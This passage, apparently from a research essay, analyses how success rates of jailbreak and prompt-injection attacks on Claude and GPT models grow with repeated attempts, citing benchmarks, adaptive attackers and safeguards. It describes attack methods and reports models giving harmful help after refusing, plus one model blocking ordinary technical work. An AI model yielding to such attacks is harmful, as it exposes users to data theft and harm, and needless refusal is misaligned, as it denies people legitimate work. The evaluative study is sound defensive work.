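A model that blocks 95% of attacks gives decent protection against someone who tries once. Its protection against a program that tries a hundred times depends on how the successful 5% are distributed. If they are concentrated in a few situations where the model is very weak, the extra attempts gain the attacker little. If the model is slightly weak everywhere, the program will succeed in nearly every situation. Both kinds of model get the same score on a single-attempt test, so telling them apart requires a test with more attempts per situation.

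### The formula for repeated attempts

Tests of repeated attacks usually consist of scenarios, each with its own goal for the attacker. In one, an agent might be summarizing a user's email while the attacker tries to make it forward private messages. Suppose that each attempt on scenario *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ. The attack success rate for the whole test is the average of this over the scenarios:

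success within *N* attempts = average over *i* of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ]

With one attempt, the attack success rate is the average of *p*ᵢ, and a few weakly defended scenarios can account for most of it. Attacks soon succeed in those scenarios, so any further growth has to come from better-defended ones. After *N* attempts, the scenarios where no attack has succeeded are mostly those where *p*ᵢ is below about 1/*N*.

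To see how training can affect the curve, suppose a model is tested on 100 scenarios. An attempt succeeds half the time in ten weak scenarios and 1% of the time in the other 90. The table shows how the results change depending on which scenarios the next model improves on.

| Change from the older model | Success at 1 attempt | Success at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 67.1% |
| Weak scenarios improve from 50% to 1% | 1.0% | 63.4% |
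| Strong scenarios improve from 1% to 0.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| All scenarios become ten times harder to break | 0.6% | 18.5% |

Fixing only the weak scenarios removes most of the failures at one attempt but barely hinders an attacker who gets a hundred. Strengthening only the other scenarios has the opposite effect. A developer who reported only one column could therefore make either change look very effective or nearly useless, depending on the column.

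The weak scenarios are the hardest cases in this test, since the model is most likely to fail there. Fixing them is therefore progress on hard cases, even though the last column barely changes. But each attempt may use a different attack, in which case *p*ᵢ is roughly the share of attacks that work in scenario *i*. Any attack that works is a hard input for the model, even if such attacks are rare. The 63.4% in the second row means that a hundred attempts would still include at least one such input in nearly two thirds of the scenarios.

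When an attacker learns from each reply, as in the adaptive tests of coding, browsing and computer use, later attempts are more likely to succeed, so the formula does not apply. The formula also requires an accurate judge, and one that is good enough for single attempts may be far too error-prone for repeated ones. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, a model that resists every attack will appear to fail in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts.

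### Uneven defences in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a real example of a model with uneven resistance to attacks. The security company Gray Swan tested it on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which contains attacks that thousands of expert testers refined against leading models in a public arena. Gray Swan kept a subset that worked on several of those models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

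If every attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, *p* = 4.7%, ten attempts would have produced at least one success in 38% of scenarios, and a hundred attempts in 99%. The measured curve starts close to this prediction but then falls well below it, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

The three figures also allow a rough guess at how the scenarios differed. If attacks worked 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the other 37%, the formula would give nearly the measured numbers.

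| Attempts | All scenarios alike | 37% of scenarios immune | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63% |

Many other mixtures would fit three data points about as well, so the 37% is only an illustration. "Immune" also means immune only to the attacks in Gray Swan's pool, and a new kind of attack might break any of those scenarios on the first attempt. But the pool contained some of the strongest attacks available, and surviving a hundred attempts is much stronger evidence of robustness than surviving one. Success rates against rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%, which would leave only about one scenario in twelve unbroken.

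Anthropic retired this benchmark in 2026 because Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. This suggests that later models resist most of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 after repeated attempts, and so that attack success has fallen even when attackers get many tries. But the attacks were old by then, and Gray Swan's next set, described below, again included some that worked.

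### Two models of the curve

Running thousands of attempts in every scenario is expensive, so researchers try to predict the rest of the curve from its beginning. This requires an assumption about how *p* varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, here called *a* and *b*, set its shape. For large *N*, the share of harmful requests that survive is then approximately

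share surviving *N* attempts = *C* × *N*⁻ᵃ, where *C* = Γ(*a* + *b*) ÷ Γ(*b*)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by the same factor, 10⁻ᵃ. If *a* is 0.4, for example, 40% of the requests that were still standing after 100 attempts will still be standing after 1,000.

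This happens because the requests that resist all *N* attempts are mostly the best-defended ones, with *p* below about 1/*N*. A Beta distribution puts roughly (1/*N*)ᵃ of all requests in that range, so *a* depends on how many requests have a *p* very close to zero. The least-defended requests account for most of the one-attempt success rate but have almost no effect on the curve at large *N*.

For this reason, two curves can cross. Feng and colleagues found an attack on GPT-4.1 mini that did worse than a rival method with one attempt but better with 15. The curves for two models can cross in the same way, so a new model that resists a single attempt better than its predecessor may still be easier to break over many attempts.

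Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 points for a simple baseline. They warn that *a* and *b* describe a particular set of requests, attack method, model and judge, and can change if any of these changes.

The Beta model fits Opus 4.5 less well. A Beta distribution matched to the success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Under the model, every scenario eventually breaks, but in a test that draws on a fixed pool of attacks, some scenarios may have no attack that works.

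Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. Biroli borrows from the physics of glassy materials and treats each harmful request as having a barrier that an attack must cross. Part of the barrier is fixed for the request. The rest varies at random with each alteration of the prompt, and it matters less when the model generates text at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Averaging over the alterations gives an effective barrier

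*E* = −ln(*p*)

A barrier of 0 means that every attempt works. At 2.3, one attempt in ten works, and at 4.6, one in a hundred. Biroli finds that barriers roughly follow a normal distribution across requests, which has a mean μ and a spread (standard deviation) σ. The share of requests surviving *N* attempts is then about

average of exp(−*N* × exp(−*E*))

A normal distribution contains fewer extremely high barriers than the Beta model implies, so the exponent keeps rising slowly instead of staying constant. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore breaks a larger share of the remaining requests than the one before. A power law fitted to the early part of the curve would overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after many attempts.

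Biroli tested this on five openly available models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using harmful requests from AdvBench. In most experiments, the attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. A fit to at most 100 alterations per request predicted the results at 10,000. This is a hundredfold extrapolation, compared with a tenfold one by Feng and colleagues. The pattern was the same with two different judges.

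That is good evidence for Biroli's curve on these models, but it doesn't show that the curve holds for other attacks. Biroli tested two kinds of random alteration and excluded attacks that improve step by step. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so its requests probably vary less than those of real attackers. The two approaches will often give developers similar answers for a few hundred attempts, but they diverge for large numbers of attempts, where few tests exist.

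### Did training raise every barrier or only some?

Comparing each request's barrier before and after training is a precise way to test whether safety gains reach the hard cases, which are the requests that started with the lowest barriers. On the pessimistic view, training raises the other barriers but leaves the lowest ones about where they were. If training against strong attacks works as its supporters expect, the lowest barriers should rise too.

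In the simplest case, training raises every barrier by the same amount Δ. The mean rises by Δ, the spread stays the same, and the whole curve shifts to the right, so an attacker needs exp(Δ) times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. A Δ of 0.7 would double the number of attempts, and a Δ of 2.3 would multiply it by ten. The spread shrinks if training mostly raises the low barriers and grows if it mostly raises those that were already high.

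Biroli tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and normally includes safety training. The mean barrier rose from 0.72 to 4.40, and the spread grew from 0.32 to 1.76. The next table gives the success rates these numbers imply for requests at four points in each distribution, assuming the barriers are exactly normally distributed.

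| Position of the request | Success per attempt, before | Success per attempt, after | Before ÷ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than 98% of requests | 92% | 41% | 2 |
| Weaker than 84% | 67% | 7% | 9 |
| Average | 49% | 1.2% | 40 |
| Stronger than 84% | 35% | 0.2% | 167 |

Training reduced attack success across almost the whole range of requests, but by very different amounts. The success rate fell to a fortieth of its earlier level on an average request, but only by about half on the requests the model resisted least. Near that end of the range, two in five attempts on a request still succeeded after training. An attacker who could choose which harmful request to make would have gained far more from choosing well than before training.

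This looks like the pessimists' pattern, but milder, because the weakest requests did improve. The gains look even in percentage points, since the rate fell by 51 for the weakest requests in the table and by 48 for an average one. But they were very uneven in the ratio of old to new failure rates, which is what the barriers measure.

This comparison calls for caution because the two versions probably did not face attacks of equal strength. Biroli set the strength of the noise separately for each model, aiming for a success rate between 1% and 5%, but the untrained model's rate for an average request was 49%. Some of the change in the mean and the spread may therefore come from the noise. The table also compares positions in the two distributions, so the weakest requests after training may not be the ones that were weakest before. Instruction training also teaches a model many things besides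 safety, and these may explain part of the change.

Other models in the same study suggest that training does not have to produce a wide spread. Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both trained as assistants, had similar mean barriers of 3.03 and 2.75, but Gemma's spread was only 0.69 and Llama's was 1.89. By the same calculation, and despite the similar means, attempts at a request with a lower barrier than 84% of the others would succeed about 10% of the time on Gemma and 42% on Llama. The noise differed here as well, and the comparison does not show which part of each company's training caused the difference.

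Nobody has published such barriers for successive versions of a leading commercial model, so the best available substitute is comparing attack success rates at several numbers of attempts. If training raised all barriers about equally, success rates should fall by a similar factor whether the attacker makes one attempt or many, as long as the rates stay low. If training fixed only the weakest scenarios, the reduction should shrink as the number of attempts grows.

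### Successive models on Gray Swan's newer test

Gray Swan's newer benchmark covers indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in outside material. It builds on a public competition in which contestants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the successful attacks and selected those that worked on several models.

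This is a static test, so successive models face the same attacks with the same budget. The table gives the estimated chance of at least one success.

| Earlier and later model | Attacks in the set | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.5% → 0.2% | 5.5% → 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 0.6% → 0.1% | 6.5% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | – | 20.8% → 20.0% |
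| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | – | 27.0% → 8.5% |

In both Anthropic pairs, the attack success rate fell at every measured number of attempts, and nothing suggests that the gain shrinks with more attempts. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate fell by a factor of 2.5 at one attempt and 2.8 at 15, a negligible difference given the rounding. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it fell about sixfold at one attempt, sevenfold at ten (from 4.9% to 0.7%) and sixfold at 15.

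However, these rates are based on very few successful attacks. The Opus test had 28 scenarios. If each counts equally, the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is equivalent to one scenario going from always failing to never failing. Anthropic reports only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in more than 7,000 runs, so chance alone could have halved or doubled its rate. An error of that size would not eliminate a sixfold improvement, but it makes the exact factor uncertain.

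Safeguards outside the model also complicate the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Gray Swan left Anthropic's misuse classifiers on, and they rerouted 60% of Fable 5's runs and 23% of Fable 5.1's to Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5.1 runs, attacks succeeded about equally often whether Fable 5.1 answered (0.07%) or Opus 4.8 did (0.06%). But because the classifiers rerouted such different shares, the two columns do not compare Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 alone.

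By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 at 15 attempts, even though it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and improved greatly on OpenAI's own tests. Those gains were clearest for direct injections, while Gray Swan's attacks are indirect. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn to resist an automated attacker yet gain little against attacks written by people.

Sol's failures were also less evenly spread across scenarios than those of the Claude models. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, the success rate would reach 38% after 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20.0%, about half of that, so Sol's failures must have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

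With GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell by more than two thirds. If every scenario had become equally harder to attack, attackers would need at least three times as many attempts to match their success against Sol. The rate at 15 attempts alone can't show whether the improvement was equal across scenarios. But Sol's failures were so concentrated that a fall this large would be hard to achieve without improving its weakest scenarios. This agrees with OpenAI's other evidence that Astra's training reached cases that GPT-5.6's had not. However, Astra was tested with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

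### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has two scores

Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, both at 15 attempts. Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan drew from contests in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's set of 1,810 also included attacks from a contest in April.

The additions made the test harder for other models too. When Anthropic expanded the set to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% at 15 attempts and from 0.2% to 0.4% at one attempt. If Opus 5 did as well as before in the original 28 scenarios, attackers must have succeeded about 14% of the time at 15 attempts in the nine new ones. Adding a few hard scenarios can therefore more than double the average attack success rate against a model.

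As with Anthropic's revised refusal tests, scores from different versions can't be compared. For example, comparing Sol's 20.0% with Astra's 8.5% would make Astra's improvement look smaller than it was.

The bias in tests built from an earlier model's failures can also arise here, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are given. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not comparable for this reason, and in its later report it leaves out models that were targets in recent contests. Sol and Astra were released after the April contest, so this bias is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

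All of these pairs predate GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How far fifteen attempts can reach

For well-defended models, measuring attack success over 15 attempts adds little to measuring it at one. When *p* is very small, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is close to *N* × *p*, so the success rate at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Fable 5.1's rate at one attempt was about 0.07% before rounding. Fifteen times that is 1.05%, and the measured rate at 15 attempts was 1.0%, so the extra attempts gave Anthropic almost no new information.

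Attack success would grow in a straight line at first whether Fable 5.1 were slightly weak in every scenario or somewhat weak in a few and immune in the rest. The two curves would differ only after more attempts. If each attempt had a 0.07% chance of success in every scenario, 1,000 attempts would succeed in half the scenarios. If the chance were 0.7% in a tenth of the scenarios and zero elsewhere, they would succeed in just under 10%. For Opus 4.5, the difference became obvious between 10 and 100 attempts. For a model as robust as Fable 5.1, it would take perhaps a thousand, but the benchmark contains fewer than 50 attacks per scenario on average.

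Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where the agent operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tasks that used software tools. The remaining weakness is therefore at least partly concentrated in computer use, where this model is weakest. Fable 5.1 may still have improved as much there as elsewhere, since its overall rate could hardly have fallen sixfold if its weakest area had stayed the same.

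Large numbers of attempts are also realistic for prompt injection, because an attacker can spread them across many people. Anthropic gives the example of sending one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker has a 63% chance of compromising at least one. At Fable 5's 0.6%, success would be almost certain. The fall from 0.6% to 0.1% removes five sixths of the risk for a single user, but an attacker who needs only one success from any inbox can offset it by sending six times as many emails. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures on ordinary requests, which millions of users send without intending an attack.

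## Whether resistance holds against attackers who adapt

Gray Swan's attacks were fixed in advance, so they mainly measure whether a model resists known tricks. If safety gains hold only against those tricks, an attacker who adapts should do about as well against a new model as against an old one.

### Static and adaptive jailbreaks on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares both kinds of attack on the same requests. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from hate speech to cyberattacks and child exploitation. An openly available model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks without help from human experts.

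Franco used four families of attack. Static disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play templates, change every request in the same way. One-shot persuasion rewrites a request once to make it sound reasonable, without seeing the model's reply. Step-by-step refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Tree search develops several versions at once and drops the least promising.

During the attacks, an AI scorer flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted a success only if at least four classified the reply as harmful. The table gives successes as a share of attempts. Fable 5.1 was tested against only two of the attack families, and refinement covered only some of the requests.

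| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Static disguises rarely worked. Franco tried six of them on every request, for 46,956 attempts per model, and succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. The disguises therefore worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. In 2023, Wei and colleagues got harmful help from GPT-4 on about a third of their requests with a single encoding. Developers seem to have largely stopped this kind of attack, but tree search still works on one request in 12 for Opus 4.8 and one in 20 for Fable 5.

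The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of adapting. Each tree search counts as one attempt even though it can involve many prompts, while a static attempt is a single prompt. In addition, about half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first of three steps, when the attacker had seen little or nothing of the model's replies. Some of the advantage therefore comes from having a capable model write new wording for each request instead of using a fixed template.

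### Refusal rate and harm rate

Fable 5 looks clearly safer than Opus 4.8 under tree search, but it also returned nothing at all to many more of the prompts. A blank reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates for only the attempts that received some reply. The two rates are related by

success rate = share of attempts answered × share of answers that were harmful

The next table separates the two factors. The shares answered come from dividing Franco's overall success rates by the rates among answered attempts.

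| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: attempts answered | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| Tree search: answers that were harmful | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: attempts answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: answers that were harmful | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it replied less often. When it did reply, tree search got harmful help from it almost as often as from Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had answered 84% of the attempts, with the same share of harmful answers, the attack's success rate would have been 8.2% instead of 5.0%.

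This supports the view that gains stop at easy attacks. Against one-shot persuasion, the weaker attack, Fable 5 answered less often than Opus 4.8, and a much smaller share of its answers was harmful. Against tree search, which lets an attacker look for a better prompt, Fable 5 still answered less often, but the harmful share of its answers was not much smaller.

The similar percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because each model answered a different set of attempts. An equal harm rate for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would mean that Fable 5's answers had become less safe if it answered mostly the milder attempts, and safer if it answered mostly the more dangerous ones. Comparing the models only on attempts that all three answered would remove this problem.

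The blanks may also have little to do with safety training. Franco's calculation counts a written refusal as an answer, not a blank. Anthropic says that an API request which triggers Fable 5's classifiers does not automatically pass to Opus 4.8, so some blanks are probably requests that a classifier stopped. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, the classifiers also intervened much more often for Fable 5 than for Fable 5.1. But only about 9% of Franco's requests concern cybersecurity, so the classifiers would have to have been triggered by many other subjects to explain all the blanks.

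Because all the requests were harmful, a blank response was a safe outcome whatever caused it. A person running these searches would have obtained harmful help 41% less often from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8. The success rate per attempt is the right figure for estimating how much harm gets through. The success rate among answered attempts is more useful for judging what would happen if attackers learned to avoid the blanks, or if Anthropic relaxed whatever caused them.

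Anthropic has a reason to relax it, since silence doesn't help a user whose request is harmless. Franco's study contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure this problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Fable 5's resistance to attack therefore came with considerable interference in ordinary technical work.

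A reply that begins with a refusal can also be unsafe. In a sample of attacks on Fable 5.1 that were unanimously confirmed as successful, Franco found that roughly a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the harmful content. In one, the model said it could not help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A judge that looked only at the opening lines would have recorded these replies as refusals.

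### A newer model that did worse

Franco compared the three models on the same requests by pooling results from tree search and persuasion, the two types of attack used on all three. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest model. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from persuasion, whose success rate rose eighteenfold. A single rewrite, made without feedback from the model, worked on Fable 5.1 almost as often as a full tree search.

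This result does not follow simply from any of the three views. On the pessimistic view, easy attacks should become steadily less effective, but persuasion was the easier of the two attacks, and most of Fable 5.1's decline was there. The decline also does not seem general, because attacks in Gray Swan's fixed set of prompt injections succeeded about a sixth as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

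The results by category fit the view that models improve most where developers focus their work. Anthropic had built classifiers for cybersecurity, and attacks in that category succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 but only 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 kept most of the improvement. In areas with less specialised protection, the models had mostly different weaknesses. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded, while Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

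Child safety is the main exception to Fable 5.1's decline, but the model improved on Fable 5 only against tree search, where the attack success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Under persuasion, the rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. The two attacks together succeeded 77 times against Fable 5 and 75 times against Fable 5.1, so the newer model was no safer overall in this category, although it was much safer than Opus 4.8.

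### How far to trust the reversal

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is seriously flawed because the two models faced different attackers. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and Fable 5.1 some months later with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. If the second attacker wrote more convincing prompts, Fable 5.1 would look weaker even if it were just as robust as Fable 5.

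Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, because a stronger attacker should have raised success rates by a similar amount in both attack families. The rise was far larger for persuasion than for tree search. But better writing could plausibly matter more in persuasion, where the attacker gets only one try, than in tree search, where a weaker attacker can make up for poor prompts by producing several and keeping the best. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, a test that would answer the question.

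The scorer also changed, but only for the tree search on Fable 5.1, where the attacking model rated its own results. The five judges confirmed 94% of the replies the new scorer flagged, compared with 60% for the tree search on Fable 5. That high rate may mean the new scorer flagged only obvious successes. The judges never saw the replies it missed, so the measured attack success rate for tree search on Fable 5.1 may be too low. This also weakens the evidence on child safety, because the improvement appeared only in the attacks that used the new scorer.

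The judges themselves differed widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Because all the results went through the same panel, a strict or lenient judge would affect every model, though not necessarily by the same amount. The number of votes required also changes the order:

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
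| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges must agree, and the gap widens as more judges are required, which suggests that Fable 5.1's harmful replies were more clearly harmful. The study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges. One of them confirmed nearly everything it was given, and the success rate for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 was about 11%, compared with 8.5% in the later version.

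Franco did not reproduce the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround the models in finished products, so the rates for real users would probably be lower. Fable 5's blank responses suggest that some filtering was still active, however. The study also had no large human check of its results. Still, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model, did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests, which gives the decline some independent support. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change better than its size.

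### Prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic's own adaptive tests cover prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, with separate results for agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen or browse the web. In coding and computer use, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts on each scenario. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive because Shade can practise on the test scenarios themselves, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

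How often attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded depended heavily on the setting. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in coding, with or without added safeguards. In computer use without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. Classifiers that look for injected instructions and warn the model reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. All these results used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

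Opus 4.6 resisted attacks in computer use better than Opus 4.5, but only when the attacker had few attempts. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, down from 28.0%, but attackers given 200 attempts broke 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) against both models. With so few scenarios, a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed, but a large one would have shown up.

Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding may not hold against stronger attacks. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attempt by an earlier version of Shade in computer use, but Anthropic and Gray Swan then developed a stronger version, which produced the 78.6% figure for the same model. Similarly, attacks on Opus 4.8 in browsing almost never succeeded in Anthropic's automated test, but professional testers who looked for new attacks in more complex web pages succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios.

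The coding results followed in May. Anthropic reported that Shade could no longer break its latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. Given 200 attempts, this attacker succeeded in 60% of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.7, but in none against Mythos Preview with extended thinking. Even so, in each setting, a score at or near zero had partly reflected the limits of the earlier attacker.

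The next table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. The models are in order of release within each family, and all faced the newer attackers.

| Model | Coding, of 40 | Computer use, of 14 | Browsing, of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 101 |
| Opus 4.8 | 23 | 7 | 81 |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Mythos Preview | 0 | 3 | 19 |
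| Mythos 5 | 8 | 4 | 71 |

These attacks are "adaptive" only in a limited sense. Shade's coding attacks were adapted to older models and then reused on newer ones, and the professional testers developed their browsing attacks against Opus 4.7. Newer models therefore have the same advantage they have in any test built from an earlier model's failures. The browsing test also allows only ten attempts per scenario.

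### Reversals between Claude releases

Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.7 in computer use, where the success rate for single attempts rose from 0.5% to 7.1%. In coding, that rate rose from 2.3% to 7.0%, although attackers given 200 attempts broke about as many scenarios as before. Opus 4.8 did better in browsing, but the attacks there had been designed for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also ran a one-week contest in which expert attackers targeted the models directly without knowing which was which. This avoids the bias from reused attacks, and Opus 4.8 was again less robust than Opus 4.7.

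Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack and interrupt legitimate work, and considers this a better trade-off. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that resistance fell for another reason, which is that Anthropic probably removed some training on adversarial situations because it was making the model dishonest. The second explanation is a guess, but both imply that resistance fell as a side effect of improving something else.

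Anthropic says added safeguards bring Opus 4.8 back in line with Opus 4.7. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that such safeguards are a patch applied at deployment and that it isn't obvious they close the gap. The figures mostly support the critique. With safeguards on for both models, attackers broke 15 coding scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 10 for Opus 4.7, and 8 computer-use scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 2 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better only in browsing, where attackers broke 5 scenarios, compared with 16 for Opus 4.7.

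Mythos 5 was likewise weaker than Mythos Preview in all three settings. The difference was small in computer use but large in browsing, where the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 5.9% to 29.7%. Yet on Gray Swan's older set of fixed attacks, Mythos 5 had the best result Anthropic had reported so far, with an attack success rate of 4.8% after 100 attempts, down from 6.1% for Mythos Preview. On that test alone, resistance to prompt injection would have appeared to be still improving.

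Opus 5, released in July 2026, reversed the decline. It did better than Opus 4.8 in every setting, and the gains extended to scenarios that had not been well defended. In coding, Anthropic's figures imply about 560 successful attempts against Opus 4.8, or 24 for each scenario that broke, and about 45 against Opus 5, or three to four for each. On average, even the scenarios that still broke had become much harder to attack.

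This is good evidence against the claim that training never improves the hardest cases, and it is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's better results against held-out attackers over several turns. But some of the progress only reversed earlier regressions. In computer use, attackers broke one of 14 scenarios with Opus 5, the same number as with Opus 4.7 two releases earlier. All of the roughly 15 successful attempts against Opus 5 were in that scenario, so about 7.5% of attempts there succeeded, which is often enough for a persistent attacker to get through.

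Opus 5's most impressive result, no successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios, came with Anthropic's auto mode safeguards turned on. Auto mode checks incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous. With it off, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and 15 when it didn't. Auto mode also reduced the number of scenarios with successful attacks from 81 to one for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to zero for Mythos 5. The three models looked almost equally safe with auto mode on, even though they differed greatly without it.

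Zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% for scenarios like these. More importantly, the testers had not developed their attacks against Opus 5 or tried to get around the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode. Anthropic was still preparing a contest for that purpose when it published the results. Until attackers have targeted the combination directly, the result mainly shows that attacks that worked on an older model fail against it.

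### How attack and defence scale with computing

The repeated replacement of Shade raises the question of whether attackers or defenders gain more when both use more resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first released in 2024 and published in 2025. They took openly available models of many sizes, trained them mostly for classification tasks such as detecting spam, and varied how much computing went into attacks and adversarial training.

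Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples to learn from it, though each example took more computing. But even against models with this training, attackers succeeded steadily more often as they used more computing. In all the models studied, attack improved faster than defence, so attackers would gain if both sides increased their computing by the same proportion.

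But when Howe and colleagues extended the trends to larger models, adversarial training seemed likely to eventually give the defender an advantage. Their models were far smaller than Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so companies may already have built models large enough for this to happen. Anthropic's results can't confirm it because they compare different models and attackers without measuring how much compute each side used.

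## Rare failures on requests that involve no attack

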